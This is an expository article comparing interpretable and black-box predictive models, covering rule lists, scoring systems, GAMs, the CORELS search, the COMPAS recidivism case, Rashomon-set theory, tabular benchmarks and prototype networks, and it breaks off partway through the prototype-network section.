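# Interpretable models versus black-box models: accuracy, data efficiency, explanation quality and trust

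## What counts as an interpretable model, and the case for using one

An interpretable model, also called a transparent model, is a predictive model restricted in form so that its users can follow how it turns inputs into a prediction. It may be a short list of if-then rules, a table of points that a doctor adds up, or a sum of curves with one curve for each variable. A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow. Courts, hospitals and lenders use both kinds to estimate who will reoffend, who has a disease and who will default. Researchers disagree about how much requiring an interpretable model helps or hurts.

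In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand, as most deep neural networks are, or if its owner keeps the formula secret. A secret formula can be simple enough that people would understand the model once it was published, but publishing a deep network's millions of weights would help very little.

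Much research leaves the black box unchanged and uses a separate method after training to explain its output. Such a post-hoc explanation may be a simpler model that imitates the original, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that most influenced a classification. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computes, and it can reproduce the model's predictions without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race in her data, so an imitation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions while wrongly suggesting that the original model used race. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the rules or points that people read are the ones that produce its predictions.

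No single test determines whether a model is interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For a table with columns such as age and blood pressure, the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few variables or few terms, but a model of photographs that used only a handful of pixels wouldn't help anyone. Rudin and colleagues also accept that many models, such as those that choose advertisements, don't need to be interpretable.

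### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that "people can follow it" might mean. Simulatability means that a person could take the inputs and parameters of the whole model and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning, as when a branch of a tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks on a new problem.

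A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with ten thousand coefficients has a well-understood training procedure and a meaning for each coefficient, but nobody can hold the whole model in mind. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are interpretable by nature, and notes that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

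Whether a model is interpretable also depends on who is reading it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, object that every definition of interpretability presupposes an observer, usually one with technical training. A transparent model can mislead a reader who does not know how to read it. They cite an experiment in which people shown a decision tree tended to pick the variable at the top as the most important, which it need not be.

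### The main families of models

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, of which the first that applies gives the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this one, which predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years:

1. Aged 18–20 and male: predict yes.
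2. Otherwise, aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences: predict yes.
3. Otherwise, more than three prior offences: predict yes.
4. Otherwise: predict no.

A 22-year-old woman with two priors falls under the second rule. A 40-year-old man with three priors matches none of the earlier rules, so the last line applies to him.

A decision tree sends each case down a series of branching tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Every rule list can be redrawn as a tree. For example, another list from Angelino and colleagues, which uses only age and priors, becomes a sparse tree with four leaves. The tree first checks for more than three priors and predicts yes for people who have them. Among the rest, it predicts no for everyone aged 25 or over. For those under 25, it predicts yes if they have two or three priors and no if they have none or one.

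A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number weights. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea, in which a total above 1 means that the patient should have a diagnostic test:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | a further 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A woman of 50 with hypertension and a body mass index of 28 scores 4 − 6 = −2 and needs no test. At 60 her score would be 2, and she would need one. Anyone can do this what-if reasoning in their head, which is much of the attraction.

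A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves, one for each variable, and adds them up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each f is a curve that a reader can plot, and g is a link function that converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the curves are added. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually log-odds. Suppose a diabetes model has a baseline of −1.0, and for one patient the glucose curve contributes +1.2 and the age curve +0.3. The total is 0.5, a probability of about 62%. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can inspect as heat maps.

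Boosted trees are a standard choice of black-box model for tabular data. A program fits one small tree, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The prediction is the sum of all the trees, which isn't readable even though each tree is. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM fitted in a similar way, but each tree uses only one variable or a pair, so all the trees for one variable add up to a single curve.

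A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, each computed from the previous layer's output, and the intermediate values have no obvious meaning. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. Given a new table, it uses the labelled rows to predict the unlabelled ones without any task-specific training. Its predictions come from a large general-purpose network and the table, so there is no formula for the task that a person could read.

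### Measuring how well a model predicts

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, depends on the cutoff the user chooses between yes and no. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without a cutoff. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three people who reoffended had predicted risks of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two who did not had 0.5 and 0.2. The reoffender has the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

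Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and true frequencies. Among people with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% should have the event. Dividing every risk in the example by ten ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC at 0.83, because the order is unchanged. A model that gives everybody the average risk is well calibrated but does not separate people at higher risk from those at lower risk. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), a logistic regression on race and the scores of COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use, also gives well-calibrated probabilities, but its AUC is only 0.68.

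### How a program finds a short rule list

The first rule list above looks like something a probation officer might have jotted down, but a program produced it from data. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which Angelino and colleagues built, looks for the list d with the smallest value of

R(d) = (share of training cases that d misclassifies) + λ × (number of rules in d)

The constant λ sets the penalty for length. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces training error by at least one percentage point. The same objective works for trees, with the number of leaves as the measure of size.

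CORELS cannot feasibly try every list. For Broward County it starts from about 122 candidate conditions, which can form roughly 1.8 million ordered lists of three and 25 billion of five. It therefore builds its lists from the top, starting with an empty list and adding one condition at a time. An unfinished list is called a prefix. Each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the training cases it catches, and a default prediction covers the cases that no rule catches.

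The first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction, so later rules cannot correct a prefix's errors. Those errors plus λ for each rule in the prefix are therefore a lower bound on the objective of every list that begins with that prefix, which makes the search feasible.

Suppose λ is 0.01, the best objective so far is 0.36, and the program reaches a two-rule prefix that already misclassifies 35% of the training cases. Its lower bound is 0.35 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.37. No list that starts with those two rules can beat 0.36, so CORELS discards the prefix and all its extensions after a single addition. A prefix with 33.5% errors has a bound of 0.355, so it remains a candidate. But any extension adds at least another 0.01, which raises the bound to at least 0.365, so CORELS discards the extensions.

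Further theorems shrink the search. A rule that catches less than a λ share of the cases cannot belong to an optimal list, and when several prefixes contain the same conditions in different orders, only the best of them needs extending. When no prefixes remain, the best list found is provably optimal. Most of the running time goes on the proof. On a set of New York stop-and-frisk records, with λ at 0.01, CORELS found the optimal list within about 0.008 seconds but needed about 70 seconds to prove that it was optimal. With λ at 0.0025, which permits longer lists, a run took about 1,600 seconds.

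The certificate covers only training error plus length, for lists built from those particular conditions, and doesn't guarantee how well a list will work on new people. But it lets researchers tell whether a poor result comes from the form of the model or from a careless search, which they can't tell with older methods. CART, a tree-growing program from 1984, picks one split at a time and never goes back to fix a bad one. Rudin and colleagues compare a CART tree with an optimised tree on a small benchmark called Monk 2. The CART tree has 16 leaves and 69% test accuracy, while the optimised tree has 9 leaves and 73%. Someone who had tried only CART might have wrongly concluded that a tree couldn't do better.

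### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least where the inputs are meaningful features. On such data, she writes, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists after proper preprocessing. Interpreting a model also shows its makers what to fix. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by 1% at most, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. She also argues on theoretical grounds that when a large and varied set of models fits the data about equally well (the Rashomon set), it probably includes a simple one.

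She argues that a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any real explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, with no indication of which ones. Other explanations simply give too little detail. Her example is a photograph whose saliency map looks essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

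The logical step is weaker than it looks because, as Sokol and Vogt point out, a post-hoc statement can be true of a model without copying it. For example, "With $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan" may be exactly right about one applicant and tell us nothing about the next. Rudin can answer that such a statement is incomplete, but that is a different objection from calling it false and needs different evidence.

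She also argues that a black box is hard to combine with information from outside the database. A judge who sees how many points a defendant gets for age and for priors can decide how heavily to weigh a new fact beside them, which a score of 7 alone does not allow. COMPAS scores, for example, leave out the current charge, and a judge who did not know this could badly misread them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found a man charged with kidnapping who received the lowest score, 1, because he had no earlier crimes.

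Her last argument is that complicated models need complicated inputs, and people make mistakes when they fill in long forms. COMPAS is her main example for this argument and for much of the rest of her case.

### COMPAS against three rules

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called equivant. Its 137-item questionnaire covers criminal record, work, drugs and family, including whether the person's mother was ever arrested, and the software returns risk scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias and released the Broward County data behind the accusation, so outsiders could test the tool against alternatives.

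Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of these records. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge within two years, and ran CORELS ten times, testing on a different tenth of the records each time. The rule lists were right in 66.5% of test cases on average and COMPAS in 66.0%, while results varied by nearly two points from one tenth to another. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, showed no statistically significant advantage. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) reports that the number of prior offences alone predicts nearly as well as COMPAS, with an accuracy of 0.64 and an AUC of 0.67, against 0.66 and 0.70 for COMPAS. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) suggests that prior convictions account for all of the tool's predictive power.

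Both of the tied models are weak predictors. About 46% of the people in the sample faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports that ProPublica made an important data mistake, and *Is your model predicting the past?* calls the dataset inadequate for developing new risk scores. CORELS also trained on the county's own records, an advantage that a general commercial product presumably lacked. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, say that they are not recommending the rule list for use. The rule list is useful as evidence that the commercial product's complexity brought no visible gain in accuracy in this county.

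The widely repeated comparison of "more than 130 inputs against three rules" needs correcting. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant insists that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs. This is partly right. The core version has 43 scales, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, and only some of them concern reoffending. Rudin and colleagues concede that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. The company's six is probably a count of composite scales and ages, since the documented formula for that score combines two ages with three scales built from many answers. Typing errors happen in the answers, so 26 is closer to the right number for this purpose.

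The more entries a form has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a form with n entries contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Entries | What the count refers to | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | age, sex and priors, for the rule list | 3% |
| 6 | the company's count | 6% |
| 26 | variables behind the violence score, at most | 23% |
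| 130 | Rudin's count | 73% |

Rudin assumes a 1% error rate per entry and writes that more than one survey in two would contain an error. That is right for a survey with 130 entries but wrong for one with 26. The 1% is not a measured rate, and many errors would leave the score unchanged. The 66.0% also came from COMPAS scores that officials had actually computed, so it already reflects any typing errors they made. But it is an average, so it doesn't show the harm to particular people.

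One of them was Glenn Rodríguez, whose parole board turned him down after a miscalculated COMPAS score. According to Rudin and colleagues, he noticed the wrong entry on his form only afterwards, and could not show that it had affected his score because the scoring was secret. Such mistakes also happen with short public scores. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system; the court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. But anyone with the right inputs can recalculate a score if the formula is public.

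COMPAS is opaque because it is proprietary. Its documentation describes a weighted sum, and Rudin says it would count as an interpretable model if the company published it. Northpointe replied that every agency using the tool already has full access to its logic, but this access does not extend to defendants.

Secrecy also allowed a misleading description of the formula to go uncorrected. The practitioner's guide gives a formula that is linear in age. Rudin and colleagues checked this with people whose current arrest was their first and who had no other record, since they should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. If the formula were linear in age, those scores would fall along a straight line. In the Broward data they follow a curve instead, with the general score dropping by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. This undermines ProPublica's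 conclusion that race raised scores even after controlling for age and criminal history, because that analysis assumed a linear relationship with age. The reconstruction is itself a conjecture that only the company, Northpointe, could confirm. Northpointe replied that the formula in the guide had been an informal description.

All of this is a strong argument against secret formulas and needlessly long questionnaires. It is much less relevant to a published neural network that nobody can interpret, which is the kind of black box most of this argument is about.

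### Which claims need testing

Some of Rudin's points hold without further experiments, such as that defendants could not check COMPAS and that a longer form has more room for error. Others are claims about how models and people behave, which data from one Florida county cannot settle.

The claim most open to challenge is that a well-made interpretable model will usually match the accuracy of the best black box on data with meaningful features. Testing it requires many datasets, strong competitors (including tabular foundation models, which came after her essay) and an honest account of the work put into each model. Whether post-hoc explanations mislead is partly a matter of how often they are wrong about the model, by how much, and whether the error affects a decision. The claim that judges and doctors can better combine a model's output with outside knowledge when the model is readable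 is a prediction about human behaviour, and people may just as well ignore the model's points or misread them.

Rudin is also confident that interpretable models expose faults. She cites a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of equipment rather than disease, and writes that with an interpretable model this "would never have gone unnoticed". That depends on whether people who inspect an interpretable model actually notice its faults.

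## What an interpretable form costs in accuracy and effort

Restricting a model to a readable form can't improve its fit to the training data, because a search over all models also covers the readable ones. This argument doesn't apply to accuracy on new cases, which the restriction seems to barely reduce on many tabular datasets. Rudin attributes this to the many different models that fit such data about equally well.

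The statistician Leo Breiman described this situation in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. He still believed that accuracy generally required complicated models. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac and Co., disagreed with Breiman. Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 variables had all performed equally well on test data, and his additive scorecard had slightly beaten a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

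The same company, now called FICO, later released credit records for a 2018 competition on explaining black boxes. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several kinds of model on these records. Boosted trees correctly predicted whether borrowers would default in 72.3% of test cases, an eight-layer neural network in 72.2%, logistic regression in 73.1% and a two-layer additive model in 73.8%. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. Scores varied by about two percentage points between test folds, so the ranking of the models means little. Despite their similar accuracy, the models relied on the variables differently. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by only 1%.

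### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to some depth, and let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data. If f* has the lowest loss in the class, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

The analyst chooses the tolerance θ. If the loss is the error rate and the best tree is wrong in 30% of cases, then with a θ of 0.01 the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set. If 1,000 out of 100,000 trees qualify, the ratio is 1%.

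A large Rashomon set would probably contain some simple models if the simple models were a random sample of the larger class. Suppose we pick 526 of those 100,000 trees at random and call them the simple class. The chance that all of them miss the Rashomon set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. Rule lists and scoring systems are not a random sample of a larger class, and they might all be far from any good model.

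Their more general theorem replaces the random draw with two assumptions. The first is that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. The second is that the loss is smooth, so that moving a distance δ changes it by at most Kδ for some constant K. If we pack the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit, each ball contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of its centre. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

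Suppose K is 1, δ is 0.02 and the best complicated model has a loss of 0.30. Its simple neighbour then has a loss of at most 0.32, which is good enough if θ is 0.02 or more. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the set of good models. If every good complicated model has a close simple neighbour, then the best one does too, so an accurate simple model exists even if good models are rare. A large set adds more such models and more room for error. A rough approximation of a good model may still be good when many different models do well, but only a very close approximation will do when the loss rises steeply on all sides of the best model.

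A great deal therefore depends on how well the simple class approximates the larger one. Rudin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that any boosted-tree model is equivalent to a single deeper tree, and that shallow trees can approximate deep ones. But the equivalent tree may be far too deep to read, and general approximation theorems don't guarantee a small model. Semenova and colleagues cite a result for approximating functions of d variables with N constant pieces on a fixed grid. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many pieces, which is four times as many for two variables and 1,024 times as many for ten. A tree can do better by placing its splits where they matter most, but whether a tree that fits on a page is good enough has to be checked for each dataset.

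There is also a gap between training data and new cases. Suppose that some simple model has an error rate within γ of the best complicated model's across the whole population. Then, with probability of at least 1 − ε, the best simple model's training error exceeds the best complicated model's true error by at most

γ + √(log(1/ε) / 2n)

where n is the number of training cases. With 10,000 cases and ε at 0.01, the second term is 1.5 percentage points. Nobody can check the premise directly, because it concerns people who are not in the data. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign instead. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to pay off.

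### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise should make Rashomon sets large in fields such as criminal justice and medicine. By noise they mean that the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. For example, whether someone reoffends within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, which no one knows on the day of release. They cite reports that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

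First, noise makes the loss more variable. If a model is wrong in a share e of cases, its loss has variance e(1 − e). If noise flips each label with probability ρ, the error rate becomes e + ρ(1 − 2e). For example, if the original error rate is 10% and noise flips a fifth of the labels, the error rate rises to 26% and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

Second, a more variable loss makes training performance a worse guide to performance on new cases. For the models in the true Rashomon set, which is defined by error in the population, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

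(2/3n) log(|R|/ε) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/ε))

with probability of at least 1 − ε. Here |R| is the number of models in the set and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 cases and |R|/ε equal to a million, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 widens the possible gap from about 5.9 to 8.2 percentage points.

Third, the analyst notices the gap by testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding label noise to four real datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen trees became shallower as the noise increased.

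Fourth, good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, a share called the Rashomon ratio. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones, so shallower trees have a higher ratio. The paper proves this for decision trees under certain assumptions and finds the same pattern in 19 datasets. Based on the packing argument, a higher ratio suggests that an even simpler model may work.

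The third step is the most doubtful, because simplifying is only one response to overfitting. An analyst can also average many complicated models, as Breiman's own random forests do, which reduces the variance but produces a model that is even harder to read. There is also less need to simplify when there are more data. With a hundred times as many cases, the square-root term in the bound is a tenth as large for the same set of models, and a complicated pattern that was hidden by noise may become learnable.

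Rudin concludes from this work that the conflict between accuracy and simplicity generally disappears on noisy tabular data, provided that "simple" includes GAMs and optimised trees. Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models he had were linear regressions and CART trees. A linear model has to change a person's score by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a GAM can represent with one curve. Rudin writes that huge neural networks have not improved results on many noisy problems, and cannot, although they dominate computer vision, where the labels are not noisy because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

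### Where the argument fails

If a complicated function produces the labels without any noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Rudin and colleagues give this as a case where simplicity will generally reduce accuracy. It arises whenever somebody trains a simple model to imitate a black box, because the black box's outputs are noiseless labels from a complicated function. A rule list may therefore predict real loan defaults as well as a neural network does but imitate that network poorly, which is a problem for post-hoc explanations that rely on a simple imitation.

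Low noise doesn't always make a problem hard, though. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has very little noise, but the digits differ so clearly that almost any method does well on it.

A simple class can also approximate badly, no matter how noisy the outcomes are. For example, a machine might usually fail when exactly one of two valves is open. A GAM without pairwise terms adds a fixed amount to the score for each open valve. If either valve alone raises the score, both together must raise it further, so the model can't assign a low risk to a machine with both valves open. A term for the pair fixes this, but a pattern that depends on three valves at once needs a term for all three, which an EBM usually lacks. A simple model that is close to a good one may also have a high loss if a tiny change to a model can make the loss jump.

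Even where a good simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Searching for the best sparse tree, rule list or scoring system can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For some of these problems, no fast method is guaranteed to come close to the best model.

### Linear models, EBMs and networks on 51 datasets

The theory leaves open how often its conditions hold in practice. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 tables, selected by hand from 1,053 used in earlier benchmarks. The selection kept only real prediction tasks with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. Each model ran with its default settings. Most were also run with the best of about 200 random settings ("tuned") and as a weighted average of the predictions from several settings ("ensembled").

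They ranked the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |

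RealMLP came first overall when tuned and ensembled, 277 points ahead of the EBM. The formula gives it an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.6925)), or about 83%, which would be roughly 42 of the 51 datasets. Its lead is 113 points (66%) with tuning alone and 44 points (56%) with default settings, so the network's advantage comes largely from tuning and averaging. This alternative response to overfitting, which the four-step argument leaves out, raised the network's rating far more than the EBM's. Averaging can also make EBMs harder to read, because the average of several models' probabilities is no longer an exact sum of curves on the log-odds scale.

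The table supports Rudin on linear models. The ensembled EBM is 373 points above the ensembled linear model, which corresponds to winning 90% of comparisons between the two. Anyone who judges interpretable models by linear regression will overestimate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model.

An Elo rating depends only on which model wins, so a lead of 0.001 in AUC counts as much as a lead of 0.1. The following results, all for tuned and ensembled models, give an idea of how much the leads vary in size. The last three tasks use root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of the prediction error, so lower is better.

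| Dataset | Rows | Measure | Linear | EBM | RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 150,000 | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Data scientists changing jobs | 19,158 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| E-commerce shipping | 10,999 | AUC | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.742 |
| Food delivery time | 45,451 | RMSE | 8.271 | 7.412 | 7.414 |
| Activity of molecules (QSAR-TID-11) | 5,742 | RMSE | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.754 |
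| Noise from an airfoil | 1,503 | RMSE | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.109 |

On the credit data, the network scores 0.001 higher, which means that out of 1,000 pairs of one borrower who got into trouble and one who didn't, it ranks one more pair correctly. That gap is smaller than the variation in scores between test splits, which was about 0.002. A network could win most comparisons by margins this small and barely change a lender's decisions. On the airfoil data, however, the network's typical error is 43% lower than the EBM's, a difference an engineer would notice.

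These examples fit the theory fairly well. Whether someone changes jobs depends on much that isn't in the table, while the sound a wing section makes follows from physics and the dataset's five measured variables, which probably interact. But nobody measured the noise in these six datasets, and I chose them to illustrate the range, so they don't test the theory.

Erickson and colleagues also measure the size of the margins. For each dataset, they calculate the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's, then average the results. For yes-or-no tasks, the error is 1 − AUC. The average is 6.4% for the ensembled RealMLP, 14.4% for the EBM and 30.6% for the linear model. These percentages can also exaggerate small differences, since raising AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the remaining error.

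TabArena does not test two of Rudin's claims. Its only readable models that can fit nonlinear relationships are EBMs, which may contain dozens of curves and heat maps. It has no optimised trees, rule lists or scoring systems, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by shrinking a model until it fits on an index card. It also doesn't build better variables from the tables it uses, whereas Rudin expects much of the benefit of a readable model to come from improving the data.

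### Tabular foundation models

Rudin's remark that neural networks can't do better on noisy tables looks less safe since tabular foundation models arrived. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which develops the model of that name, gives the untuned model an Elo rating of 1866 on TabArena's 51 datasets. The tuned and ensembled RealMLP has a rating of 1474 in the same table, so TabPFN-3.5 should win about 91% of their comparisons. The table doesn't include an EBM, and older EBM ratings can't be compared with these because Elo depends on which models take part. RealMLP, for example, had a rating of 1569 in 2025. TabPFN-3.5 would presumably beat an EBM on most of these datasets, but the ratings don't measure by how much.

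TabArena splits its tables at random, which makes for an easier test than most real uses. A hospital may buy a model trained on other hospitals' patients, and a bank applies last year's model to this year's customers. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes grouped splits, where the test cases come from a group that is absent from the training data, and temporal splits, where they come from a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall there, but tuned and ensembled neural networks still lead on the grouped, temporal and large tables. Size explains part of this, since many of the temporal tables are also large. Prior Labs reports that its model matches the best competitors on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows. For some of the grouped tasks, the company included the group identifier in the model's input, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

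The best models on these harder tables are still black boxes, so TabPFN-3.5's weakness there is not evidence for interpretable models. The published comparison covers other foundation models, boosted trees and neural networks, and does not show how an EBM would perform at a new hospital.

### The work of building a readable model

Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for many tables. Rudin and colleagues obtained the seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds, and a GAM with 11 variables and an AUC of 0.79 in 3.15 seconds. The choice of software matters a lot. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsets of the data. Newer programs can list every good sparse tree for a problem of reasonable size within minutes.

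EBMs train more slowly than some black boxes and faster than others. In TabArena, tuning an EBM took a median of 1,332 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 417 for LightGBM, 1,658 for CatBoost (another boosted-tree program) and 6,565 for RealMLP. With default settings, the EBM took 4.7 seconds and LightGBM took 2.0. The tuned EBM made predictions faster than any other tuned model, at 0.02 seconds per 1,000. But for anyone with a suitable graphics processor, the easy option is now a black box, TabPFN-3.5, which needs no tuning and took 1.8 seconds per 1,000 rows to fit in Prior Labs' measurements.

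People's time is harder to save. Rudin and colleagues advise analysts to train black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then try to match it with an interpretable model. This is sensible, but analysts have to do the job twice. Rudin and colleagues also write that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they get, because they can see what is wrong with it. A doctor may object that the predicted risk falls where it should rise, and the analyst then has to add a constraint and run the search again. To avoid this, they suggest computing the whole Rashomon set in advance and letting the expert browse it. For the COMPAS data, one such tool displays the 1,365 best sparse trees. This avoids repeated searches, but the expert still needs time to look through the models.

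Sometimes that time improves the data, as in Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. Rudin recalls that the power engineers could discuss the team's logistic regression models, and that their comments helped the team find faults in the dataset and redefine the problem.

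Her account is first-hand and plausible, but she doesn't report how much accuracy improved or compare her team with one that showed the engineers a black box with post-hoc explanations. Corrected data can also help every kind of model, so a team could use a readable model to find the faults and then train a black box on the corrected data. The manhole project is therefore a good argument for building an interpretable model at some stage, but a weaker one for deploying it. However, the black boxes had offered no advantage on data this noisy.

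A company that pays for this work may struggle to earn the money back. Anyone who has seen the four-line rule list for Broward County can use it for free, and Rudin and colleagues note that companies often don't want to release models that could help their competitors. A large network is easier to charge for. Prior Labs lets people download TabPFN-3.5 for research and evaluation, but requires a paid licence for commercial use and keeps the workings of its most accurate version secret.

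Readable models can still be profitable. Fair, Isaac sold scorecards, and Breiman conceded to Hoadley that this was "a sellable item" for clients who want to know what is going on. But a seller can explain a formula to its clients and hide it from everyone else, as Northpointe says it does with COMPAS.

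## Neural networks for images and language that are built to be interpretable

Rules, points and curves suit tables because each column already means something. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and none of them means much alone. A rule such as "if the pixel in row 80, column 112 is red, predict a woodpecker" fails when the bird moves its head. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, but the order of pixels and words matters. A tree that tests one pixel at a time, or a GAM that adds up a curve for each pixel, would need too many terms for anyone to read just to describe a beak.

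Researchers who want an interpretable model of images or text use a neural network to process the pixels or words. Some make the final prediction a short calculation from pictures or named concepts. Others remove most of the connections inside the network so that people can trace the ones that remain.

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Rudin co-wrote the paper. For birds, the network works as follows:

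1. An ordinary image network, the backbone, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe one patch of the picture.
2. The network stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Each prototype is the description of a real patch from a training photograph, such as a woodpecker's head.
3. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell in the grid and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
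4. A weighted sum of the similarity scores gives each species a total, and the highest total wins.

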